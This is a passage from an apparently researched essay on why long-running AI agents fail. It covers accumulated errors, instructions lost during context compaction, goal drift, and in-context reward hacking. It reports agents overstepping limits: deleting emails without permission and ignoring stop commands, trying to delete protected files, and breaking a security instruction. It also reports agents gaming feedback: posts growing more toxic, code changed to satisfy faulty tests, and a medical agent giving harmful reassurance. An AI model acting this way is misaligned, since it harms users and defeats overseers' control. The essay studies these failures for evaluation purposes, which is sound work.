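The main experiment put each of 19 models through a chain of ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a separate session in which the model received only the current documents and one instruction, so it could not see its earlier mistakes in a conversation history or lose track of an old instruction. If a session changed an amount in the ledger, the change could reach later sessions only through the ledger.

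After 20 interactions, the average score across all models was about 50. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, scored 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5, an average loss of about 25%.

Individual documents usually lost content in sudden drops, although the averages suggest a steady decline. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and such failures account for 80% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. With GPT 5.4, 14% of the documents had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. A reviewer who checked only the first round trip would therefore find no critical failure in 86% of the documents.

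These results show that errors persist, but not that they cause new ones. Even if every session were as reliable as the first, the score would still fall if no session repaired earlier damage, because the comparison is always with the original document. There is some evidence of further harm. In the steps from the worst round trips, with scores below 20, a judge model classed 8% of the instructions as impossible to carry out because of earlier damage to the document.

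Laban and colleagues also report that each additional 1,000 tokens in a document lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. They describe this harm as snowballing, but equal harm from every round trip would have lowered the score by about 7 points after ten, so the figures show accumulation without acceleration. To find out whether damaged documents cause new errors, a tester would have to repair some of them between sessions and compare the results. *ChainSWE* made a similar comparison for code, and its fresh agents fixed far fewer bugs when they inherited uncorrected repairs.

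### Predicting twenty interactions from two

If a tester started every round trip from an undamaged document, the model would keep getting roughly the score it gets after one round trip, or two interactions. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 look equally good at that point, with scores of 91.5 and 91.1. After 20 interactions, GPT 5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1.

The tester might account for accumulated errors by assuming that each round trip preserves the same share of what is left. Ten round trips would then preserve 0.915¹⁰, or 41%, for GPT 5 and 0.911¹⁰, or 39%, for Kimi K2.5. These forecasts are too low by 7 points for GPT 5 and 25 points for Kimi K2.5, so GPT 5 is wrongly forecast to do better.

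The calculation resembles the product rule for probabilities, but it multiplies similarity scores. A score of 91.5 could mean, for example, that the model never damages 83% of documents and removes half the remaining content from the other 17% in every round trip. The average score would then be 91.5 after one round trip, although only 83% of documents came back intact. After ten round trips it would be 83, whereas the calculation gives 41.

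The critical failures do provide a probability, the chance that a document suffers at least one. If that chance were the same in every round trip, the first round trip would be enough to predict the tenth. The lower half of the table shows that this prediction also fails.

| | GPT 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 2 interactions | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| Score after 20, predicted | 41 | 39 |
| Score after 20, measured | 48.3 | 64.1 |
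| Documents with a critical failure after 2 | 14.9% | 18.5% |
| Documents with a critical failure after 20, predicted | 80% | 87% |
| Documents with a critical failure after 20, measured | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Short tests are more useful for comparing models than this pair suggests. Laban and colleagues chose a striking example, but none of the 19 models moves more than three places in the ranking between two interactions and 20. The score after 20 interactions is much harder to predict. Raising the two-interaction score to the tenth power underestimates it for every model, by 7 to 31 points, probably partly because some documents are more fragile than others and partly because edits are repeated.

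### How far the DELEGATE-52 results apply

Most documents came with fewer than ten editing tasks, so Laban and colleagues reused some to fill ten round trips. Reuse makes the models look better than new tasks would. In a smaller comparison, GPT 5.4 ended at about 87 when it repeated one edit and at about 67 when it rotated through all the document's edits. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, the models kept losing content, though more slowly, and GPT 5.4 finished below 60.

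The results would probably be better with a good agent. In the main experiment, a model had no tools and had to write out the whole edited document, so it could damage parts that the instruction did not concern. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models did about 6 points worse on average with the tools, and GPT 5.4 did 3 points worse. They often still wrote out the files themselves instead of editing them with code, and Laban and colleagues note that this was not an optimised agent. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much content an agent would lose if it changed only the relevant lines and compared the result with the previous version.

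The damage also depends on the type of document. Of the 19 models, 17 handled Python files with almost no loss over 20 interactions. Python was the only field where most models reached 98, the score at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. The overall loss of 25% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular job, and a database migration done mainly through tested scripts might lose far less.

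The scores will also become outdated quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o ended at 14.7, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, ended at 71.5.

### Which cut hides which route

Testers who run subtasks separately usually give the agent both a correct starting file or database and a fresh context. The correct starting data hides inherited damage, such as the lost zeros, and the fresh context hides errors that the agent would have picked up from its own record, such as a miscount that it keeps copying. Testers can also use either condition without the other. DELEGATE-52 uses fresh contexts but leaves the damage in the documents, so self-conditioning across sessions cannot explain its falling scores. The running-total experiment keeps the history and has no files.

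When an agent has both a conversation history and a database, a tester can let it make mistakes, then correct the database and leave the history unchanged. Any remaining harm must then come from the history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) uses this method to separate the effects of the history from those of the environment. It notes that researchers had previously established self-conditioning only with inserted histories and no environment.

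The paper's title describes a practical danger of doing the opposite, when a tester or a working system clears the errors from the history but leaves them in the environment. In the migration example, an agent that can still read its conversion command has a clue to why several thousand orders have no matching customer. An agent whose history has been cleared sees only the orders, and might conclude that the customers never existed and delete the orders.

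An agent's record of its mistakes can be useful as well as harmful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents which had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types, although some types may be easier to recover from. *LEAD* (2026) found that isolating the steps of a long puzzle made models more reliable. However, its method keeps some neighbouring steps in view, because a model that sees only one step has too little information to correct an earlier mistake.

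## Instructions and facts lost during a long run

An agent can make its first mistake late in a task because it no longer acts on something it read hours before. Suppose a company tells an agent at the start of a migration never to alter billing records. The agent obeys for five hours. In the sixth, it finds duplicate customers and merges them, which changes the customer number on several hundred invoices.

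### How an agent loses a rule

As command output fills the context, the billing rule ends up tens of thousands of tokens away from the agent's next action. The rule is still in the context but may have little effect on the model's output.

When the context is nearly full, the software that runs the agent makes room through *compaction*. Typically it prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the old messages and has the agent continue from the summary. If the summary lists the finished and unfinished tables but leaves out the rule about billing records, the agent loses the rule. The next summary is unlikely to restore it, because the model writes that one from the first summary.

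Facts can disappear in the same way, or they can change. Suppose the agent suspects in the first hour that the prices are in euros, and its notes say "prices in euros". By the fifth hour, nothing in the context shows that this was a guess. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of a similar problem in agents' long-term memory. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the stored version of a claim dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

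A careful tester who runs a subtask separately puts both the rule and the correct currency in the fresh agent's prompt, so the test does not show whether an agent would forget the rule or use the old currency during a long run.

### An inbox emptied without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). This had worked well on a small test inbox, but the agent started deleting emails when she used it on her real one. She said she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). It reportedly continued despite repeated commands to stop, until she shut it down on the computer it was running on (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*,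 2026).

Yue said that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. If she is right, her test inbox had the same flaw as a split evaluation, because it was too small for the failure to occur. Her explanation is uncertain, though, because she had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and said she might have missed one. The published reports rely on her own account.

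Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed that compaction can produce this failure. They told an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

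The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). When Wang, Zhang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

Restating the rule therefore helped but did not undo all the harm. In one reported session, the summary had also redefined the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so even with the rule restated, the agent would still have been working from a wrong description of the job. A subtask test would miss this problem too, because its agent starts without the faulty summary.

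### What summaries leave out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then measured the loss more broadly with a test suite called ConPACT. ConPACT covers *side constraints*, which are instructions about how to do a task, such as showing the user a draft before sending any email. They inserted such constraints into long conversations, compacted the conversations, and had a model judge whether each constraint was still there. On average, the summaries and other shortened versions kept only 17% of the constraints.

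In one set of tool-use conversations, user constraints were lost more often when the context was longer. Retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept between 9% and 38% of constraints, depending on the summarising prompt and how the user had phrased the constraint. Retention was higher when the user called the constraint important or placed it near the end.

The low average partly reflects an artificial setup. To reach 100,000 tokens, Wang, Zhang and colleagues often joined separate conversations, about 128 per context in one dataset. A model could reasonably assume that a rule from the first conversation had expired, although the rule was usually worded to apply for the rest of the session. But the researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, using the agents' original trajectories, and no method kept more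 than 28.6% of them.

More capable models do better, but they also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The opening message contained three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The table shows how many of these rules the summaries omitted.

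| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Averaged across the models, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to summaries being repeatedly summarised. Some of it probably comes from the mix of models. When compaction was set to trigger at the earliest point they tested, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the late summaries come mostly from models that compact often, and those models drop more rules from the start.

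Results were better in real coding sessions. From 44 sessions between users and agents, Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that still applied when compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge. Summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. The migration's billing rule is a limit of this last kind.

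Salle and colleagues suspect that models write summaries to help themselves continue the task, which an agent can do without knowing what it must not touch. In their tests, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no measurable difference whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens, at 380,000 or in between. These agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the context. An evaluation of the whole run can therefore also miss a lost rule if it scores only the finished program.

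An agent that loses a rule does not necessarily break it. Some agents in this study cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may instead make an agent less likely to restate it.

### Keeping the user's words

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes agents to lose constraints. Part of its evidence is an earlier study in which agents solved as many software problems when placeholders replaced old tool outputs as when a model summarised the history. That comparison cannot settle the question because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods left the original task prompt in place, so neither could lose the rules in it. Shortening without rewriting can also cause severe losses. One method in ConPACT,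 which kept the five most recent turns word for word and deleted everything else, lost practically every constraint from the start of a conversation.

A more effective remedy is to store the user's constraints separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any constraints and attach the list to each summary. The list contained more than 90% of the constraints. On two-option questions testing whether a model would follow the constraints, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

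### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Models can also mishandle information that is still in the context. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user tells an agent never to touch the payments data. During a later clean-up, the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables, although the instruction is still in its history. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites similar findings by Gamage that models followed prohibitions less reliably as conversations grew longer, which Gamage attributes to the model's attention being spread over more text. A larger context would postpone compaction but would not solve this problem.

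The order in which information arrives can matter even in a short conversation. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions that normally come in one message into several pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to reach 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Another model, playing the user, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate one message at a time.

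Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance fell from 90% when the models received the full instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces, although they had extra chances when the instruction was divided. A conversation counted as a success as soon as any answer was correct.

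The models' best runs were only slightly worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task grew considerably. The models often proposed a complete solution too early, assumed the missing details, and then kept relying on that solution when new information arrived. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the early answer was a guess made before the model had the facts.

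The drop appeared even in conversations with only two turns, so it doesn't require a long history or compaction. It also suggests that many earlier tests of conversation overstate how well models do with real users, who explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues call these tests *episodic* because each turn sets a subtask that a judge can evaluate separately, so the model never has to combine partial instructions from several turns.

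The simulated users were unrealistic in one way that made the task easier and another that made it harder. They always supplied all the necessary information eventually, which real users may not do, but they never told a model that its early guess was wrong.

Two follow-ups from 2026 suggest that the problem is at least partly fixable. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models misread what the user intends rather than lacking the ability to do the task. They added a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, like those in a careful prompt for a subtask test, which significantly reduced the drop in performance.

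Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to respond to instructions split across messages as they do to instructions given all at once. The trained models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues say that even frontier models still do worse when instructions are split, but the 65% average comes from 2025 models and should not be applied to current ones.

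### Whether length is to blame

Wang, Bai and colleagues claim that in their benchmark, HORIZON, success rates fall as tasks get longer and memory failures make up a growing share of all failures. Both trends should appear if length by itself made agents lose information, but the published figures support only the fall in success rates.

HORIZON lengthens short tasks in two ways. *Depth* extension inserts steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as checking permissions before changing a file. *Breadth* extension joins independent tasks. For example, a web agent might have to summarise reviews of a brush, find the price of a cancelled order and find the price of a pending one. Wang, Bai and colleagues define a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent that repeats itself does not make the task longer.

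Wang, Bai and colleagues collected 3,132 trajectories, mainly from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. In every domain, success fell sharply once tasks contained more than a few parts. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7% as tasks got longer. The success rates at the shortest length on websites and operating systems are somewhat inflated, because they built the longer tasks in those domains from short ones that GPT-5-mini had already solved in a trial run.

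The robot results cannot come from forgetting during a long run, because the model wrote its whole plan before the arms moved and had no growing history to lose track of. The task became longer and harder to plan, but the agent's run hardly changed.

To find out why agents failed, a model judge sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories:

- *environment*: the agent misses a change or an error in its surroundings;
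- *instruction*: the instruction is unclear, or the agent misunderstands it;
- *false assumption*: the agent treats something unverified as true;
- *planning error*: the agent chooses wrong steps or a wrong order;
- *history error accumulation*: later steps build on an earlier mistake;
- *catastrophic forgetting*: the agent stops applying something it knew, often while the text is still in the context;
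- *memory limitation*: the information no longer fits in the context, or a summary has dropped it.

Wang, Bai and colleagues state that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks grow longer, but they break failures down by domain and by model, not by length, so their figures do not show this shift. The figures do show a large difference between the two models. Planning errors were the most common category for both, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's, but memory limitation accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and only 2% of Claude's. One chart of these shares labels the models as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there is some doubt about which models produced them.

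The check on the judge used a small sample. Two experts labelled the same 40 failed trajectories and reached a kappa of 0.61. The judge's agreement with one human annotator, also on 40 trajectories, was higher, at 0.84. Since the experts often disagreed with each other, the 0.84 shows that the judge labelled much as one person did, but it doesn't show that the labels were correct. A sample of 40 also gives little evidence about rare categories such as history error accumulation, which made up 0.1% of the operating-system failures and did not appear in the other domains.

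*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether agents fail because their context is full. Agents must discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, an agent moves around a grid where five letters have unknown effects on its score or energy. In another, it crossbreeds imaginary organisms to work out how they inherit traits. All five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, did worse than human participants.

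In the standard runs, trajectories averaged between 23,000 and 79,000 tokens, depending on the model and environment. The context could hold 128,000, so most agents probably failed before filling it. But the software deleted the oldest messages once there were more than 200, and some models averaged almost 100 tool calls per run. If each call produced two messages, some of those runs would have lost their earliest observations.

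Luo, Zhang and colleagues name *in-context locking* and gaps in basic abilities as the two main causes of failure. An agent locks when it settles on an early pattern and does not move on from it. Locking differs from forgetting because the agent holds on to an early conclusion too firmly.

Shorter runs did not have a consistent effect. When models could decide when to stop, DeepSeek-V3 cut its average run in the breeding environment from about 61,000 tokens to 11,000 and scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about four points in both the grid and breeding environments. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of steps having kept Gemini from exploring enough, but its runs became shorter on average. Qwen3-235B also stopped much earlier in a third environment, but its score fell by more than six points.

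One experiment varied the number of letters in the grid from one to five in an attempt to isolate the effect of length. Scores fell and tool calls rose as the number of letters increased. But each letter also adds a rule to discover, so the problem got harder as well as longer.

Splitting such an investigation into subtasks would hide an agent's tendency to stick with a wrong idea, much as it hides a forgotten rule. A tester who starts an agent halfway through has to provide the findings so far, and if those findings are correct, the agent never has to give up a wrong idea of its own.

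## Goals that shift during a long run

An agent can have every instruction in its context and still start working towards a different goal. Suppose the company tells the migration agent to move every customer record. The new system rejects records with malformed addresses, so the agent repairs them and tracks the number of rejections. In the third hour it deletes a record that it cannot repair, which lowers the number just as a repair would. By the sixth hour it deletes most rejected records without trying to repair them. The migration finishes with no rejections, but 4,000 customer records are missing from the new system.

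*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its instructed goal during an episode. It differs from forgetting because the instruction is still in the context, so compaction cannot be the cause. It also differs from random inconsistency. An agent that occasionally deletes a record is unreliable, but its goal isn't shifting if it does so no more often in the sixth hour than in the first.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses the term more widely, to include cases where the intention is absent from later contexts, which it calls commitment drift. In what it calls binding drift, the goal and the things it concerns are both in the context, but the model no longer connects them. For example, an agent might still have the instruction not to alter billing records but fail to apply it to a table called "invoices".

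Researchhave proposed several causes. The agent may imitate its own earlier deletions, a form of self-conditioning. Something it encounters, such as an email from a manager impatient about the rejections, may push it toward a different goal. An intermediate goal may also occupy the agent for so long that it replaces the final one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines drift in this last way, as a temporary subgoal that comes to dominate the overall task. Its examples include an agent that keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needs, and a checking agent that rejects results which already meet the overall goal. One run can involve all of these causes, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart.

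### A simulated fund manager

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the agent sees the available stocks and buys and sells through tools. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context, gives the agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owns. The fast-growing stocks also have high emissions, so the agent cannot pursue both goals.

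In the first experiment, the agent received, over 30 quarters, emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no instructions to change. For instance, a pension fund might complain that the environmental policy was costing retirees money.

Arike and colleagues scored each run against a baseline run without such pressure. *Drift through action* is how much less of its budget the agent invests in line with its goal than in the baseline. An agent that puts 80% into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. *Drift through inaction* applies when the agent should sell stocks that conflict with its goal. It is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks, minus that share in the baseline. Both scores count negative differences as zero, so random variation alone produces a positive average, and small scores are weak evidence of drift.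 For example, an agent that invests ten percentage points more than the baseline in half its runs and ten points less in the other half scores 0.05, even though it has not shifted on average.

All four models drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only this goal and ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. The baseline runs always used the stronger prompt, so some of the difference under the plain prompt may come from the wording, and the scores may exaggerate the effect of the emails. The emails caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value.

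Arike and colleagues tested whether an intermediate goal could take over by telling agents to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then to minimise emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. The agents had to notice for themselves when the profit phase was over. That phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and ten more followed, so the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, though to very different degrees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. When no emails pushed it towards profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but kept more of the old ones as the profit phase grew longer. The models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advised against using the task to compare later models.

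Their experiments on what causes drift matter more today. In one, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The instructions were just as far back in the context, but most drift scores were much lower, so distance explains little of the drift. In another, they kept the user's messages and replaced everything the agent had written and done with sentences of random characters. The more of these sentences the history contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, and the models that had drifted most in the original task tended to do worst.

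This suggests that agents drift largely because they imitate patterns in their context, but the evidence is indirect. An agent that copies nonsense gets the maximum drift score because it fails to use its tools, even though it has not adopted a rival goal. Most correlations with the original task were not statistically significant. In a third experiment, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet drifted through action for the first time when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini, but most of the differences in that experiment were not statistically significant either.

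Imitating its own earlier actions can also keep an agent on its goal. An agent that starts well and receives only emails can repeat its correct purchases each quarter. When the profit phase ends, the agent has to act against everything in its history, and the stronger prompt no longer prevented drift then.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from small fluctuations, all the newer models held to the profit goal through 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted away from that goal.

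Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the 30-quarter history of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten more quarters. The system prompt still contained the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

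A tester who ran quarters 31 to 40 separately, with a correct portfolio and a fresh context, would call Qwen and Gemini robust. Each agent would have the profit goal and no record of anyone buying low-emission stocks, so it would presumably buy for profit, as it did in the opening quarters of its full runs. Repeating the test would not reveal the failure, because every repetition leaves out the history that causes it.

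Even an evaluation that covers the whole episode can miss this failure if one agent does all the work, since the same models completed 30 quarters without drifting. The evaluation has to include a handover between agents. For example, a company might use a cheap model for the first hours of a migration and have a stronger one take over after the cheap one has begun deleting records.

Only part of what Menon and colleagues measured was a change of goal. The newer models inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio along with its history, and the study's score covers the stocks an agent holds as well as those it buys. An agent that takes over a fund full of low-emission stocks therefore starts with a high score and has to sell them to lower it. In a version where the goal changed after 32 quarters, most models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings, and only GPT-5.1 consistently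 got its score down to zero. After the handover in the pressure experiment, GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt made explicit that its budget included stocks it already held. Unclear instructions and the failure to sell old holdings therefore explain part of the result, but not why Qwen and Gemini kept making trades that increased the drift.

An agent's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions but kept the history. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the thinking version of Claude switched to the new goal.

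The effect depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue while messages urged them to prioritize by medical need. Most models returned to the assigned goal even when they inherited a history in which the agent had already drifted from it. Qwen3-235B was the main exception.

A short test of obedience predicted these results poorly. Menon and colleagues gave each model a system prompt with instructions to pursue profit, directly followed by a user message with instructions to keep emissions low, and counted how often the model followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B did so third most often, behind the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most susceptible to inherited drift.

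Direct pressure can also still lead a recent model to break its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports a programming experiment with GPT-5 mini, the model that returned to the profit goal even after GPT-4o mini's history. The model was told to save time by relying on a stored login check, but comments in the code gave reasons for checking again before sensitive operations. Each of the ten runs had 12 tasks in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average. A model judge that counted only deliberate violations found none at first, but by the ninth task GPT-5 mini broke the instruction in every run.

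GPT-5 mini drifted far less when the instructions required security and the comments argued for speed than when the two were reversed. Saebo and colleagues found the same asymmetry in most of their comparisons and infer that models abandon an instruction more readily when it conflicts with something they value strongly. The violations that favored security made the code safer, but a company that checked only the first task would still be wrong about whether the agent follows its rules. Someone who can edit the code could also exploit this tendency by inventing security concerns.

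### When the agent's own output creates the pressure

In the trading and programming tasks, researchers wrote the messages that pushed the agent off course. An agent can also push itself off course if its output changes its surroundings and it then reads the result. Suppose an agent writes posts for a social network, tries to get more responses, and sees how many each post gets. If a sharp post gets more than a mild one, the agent makes the next one sharper, and its posts can become hostile even though nobody asked for that.

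Pan and colleagues described this effect in 2024 and called it *in-context reward hacking*, because the agent exploits a flawed measure of success during the run, without further training. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts two findings from Pan and colleagues. A GPT-4 agent that tried to increase engagement with its tweets also made them more toxic, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

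Wan and colleagues give a formal definition. Let τₜ be the trajectory up to step t, and let people rate its helpfulness, H, and its safety, S. In-context reward hacking has occurred if

H(τₜ) > H(τ₁) and S(τₜ) < S(τ₁)

Both conditions compare a later point with the first step, so a test that ends after one step cannot detect the effect. More test inputs would not solve this. A tester could give the agent 1,000 topics and receive 1,000 harmless tweets, because the input that leads to a toxic tweet is the agent's own previous tweet and the response to it, which do not exist until the loop has run.

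The effect has since appeared in other models. Wan and colleagues found that toxicity tended to rise in 76% of GPT-4's tweet sequences, 69% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 85% of Llama 3.1 405B's. The figure for GPT-3.5 was 55%, which is weak evidence by itself because chance alone would produce a rise in about half of the sequences. In simulated tasks with tools, GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged unsafe behaviour of this kind in 22% to 33% of cases, depending on the model.

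These models are old, but *COBALT* (2026) also reports considerable in-context reward hacking in the latest models of early 2026. The models wrote code, received incorrect test results that they could not alter the tests to fix, and often changed their code to satisfy the faulty feedback.

Feedback can also carry over from one episode to the next through an agent's memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases in which an agent remembered earlier actions and the ratings they had received. In one, a medical agent that had earned good ratings by reassuring people advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the well-rated action at someone's expense in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, as in a fresh-context test, no model did so in any of the cases. Telling the models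 to treat the memories only as a reference lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Such a change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its results collapsed. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have seen no warning, though one simulation cannot show how typical this is.

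Developers can build the same pressure into the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models for the approval of simulated social-media audiences. Engagement rose by 7.5%, but disinformation rose by 188.6% despite instructions to stay truthful.

### Consistent or incoherent failure

Goal drift pushes an agent's failures in a consistent direction. But Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that failures become less consistent as models reason longer and take more actions. They expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

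They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from differences between runs (variance) rather than from error that all runs share (bias). It rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions for every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on tasks ranging from science questions to software repairs.

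In software repairs, each run passes or fails a set of tests. If an agent passes a given test in a share q of its runs, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence is q. It is 0 for a test that the agent always fails and 0.9 for one that it fails in a tenth of its runs. Error-incoherence rose with task length, so more of the failures on longer tasks were on tests that the agent passed in other runs.

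Bias and variance do not show what an agent was trying to do. GPT-5's failures on the METR tasks it never completed would count entirely as bias, although it may simply have lacked the ability. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that Hägele and colleagues shift from their technical definition of incoherence to the everyday meaning of the word. Their measure of incoherence also combines mechanisms that need different remedies, according to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*.

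The effect of length is also uncertain, because models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts were still more incoherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long attempts would end in more varied answers whoever wrote them, because a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can.

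None of these objections shows that long runs fail consistently. But the results do not contradict the drift studies, because the questions and software repairs had one fixed goal, with no emails arguing for another and no long phase spent pursuing a different one.

The accounts predict different results when the same episode is run repeatedly. Suppose a tester runs the eight-hour migration 20 times and finds deleted customers in many of the runs.

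| Cause of the deletions | Differences between runs | Change that should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Deletions occur at different times and affect different records | Have several runs vote on each deletion |
| Emails urging speed | Most runs shift towards deleting as the emails accumulate | Remove the emails |
| An intermediate goal that took over | More runs delete records if clearing rejections takes longer | Shorten that phase |
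| Feedback from the rejection count | Most runs lower the count, perhaps by different means | Hide the count |
| Imitation of its own history | Runs with an early deletion go on deleting, and the others rarely start | Replace the early deletions in the history with repairs |

A tester who looks only at the results can easily mistake imitation for incoherence. Suppose ten of the 20 runs delete every rejected record and the other ten delete none. The error-incoherence is 0.5, even though each run is consistent throughout. Similarly, when Menon and colleagues changed agents' goals partway through, the agents almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. The tester needs the trajectories to recognise this pattern, because they show whether one early deletion preceded all the others.

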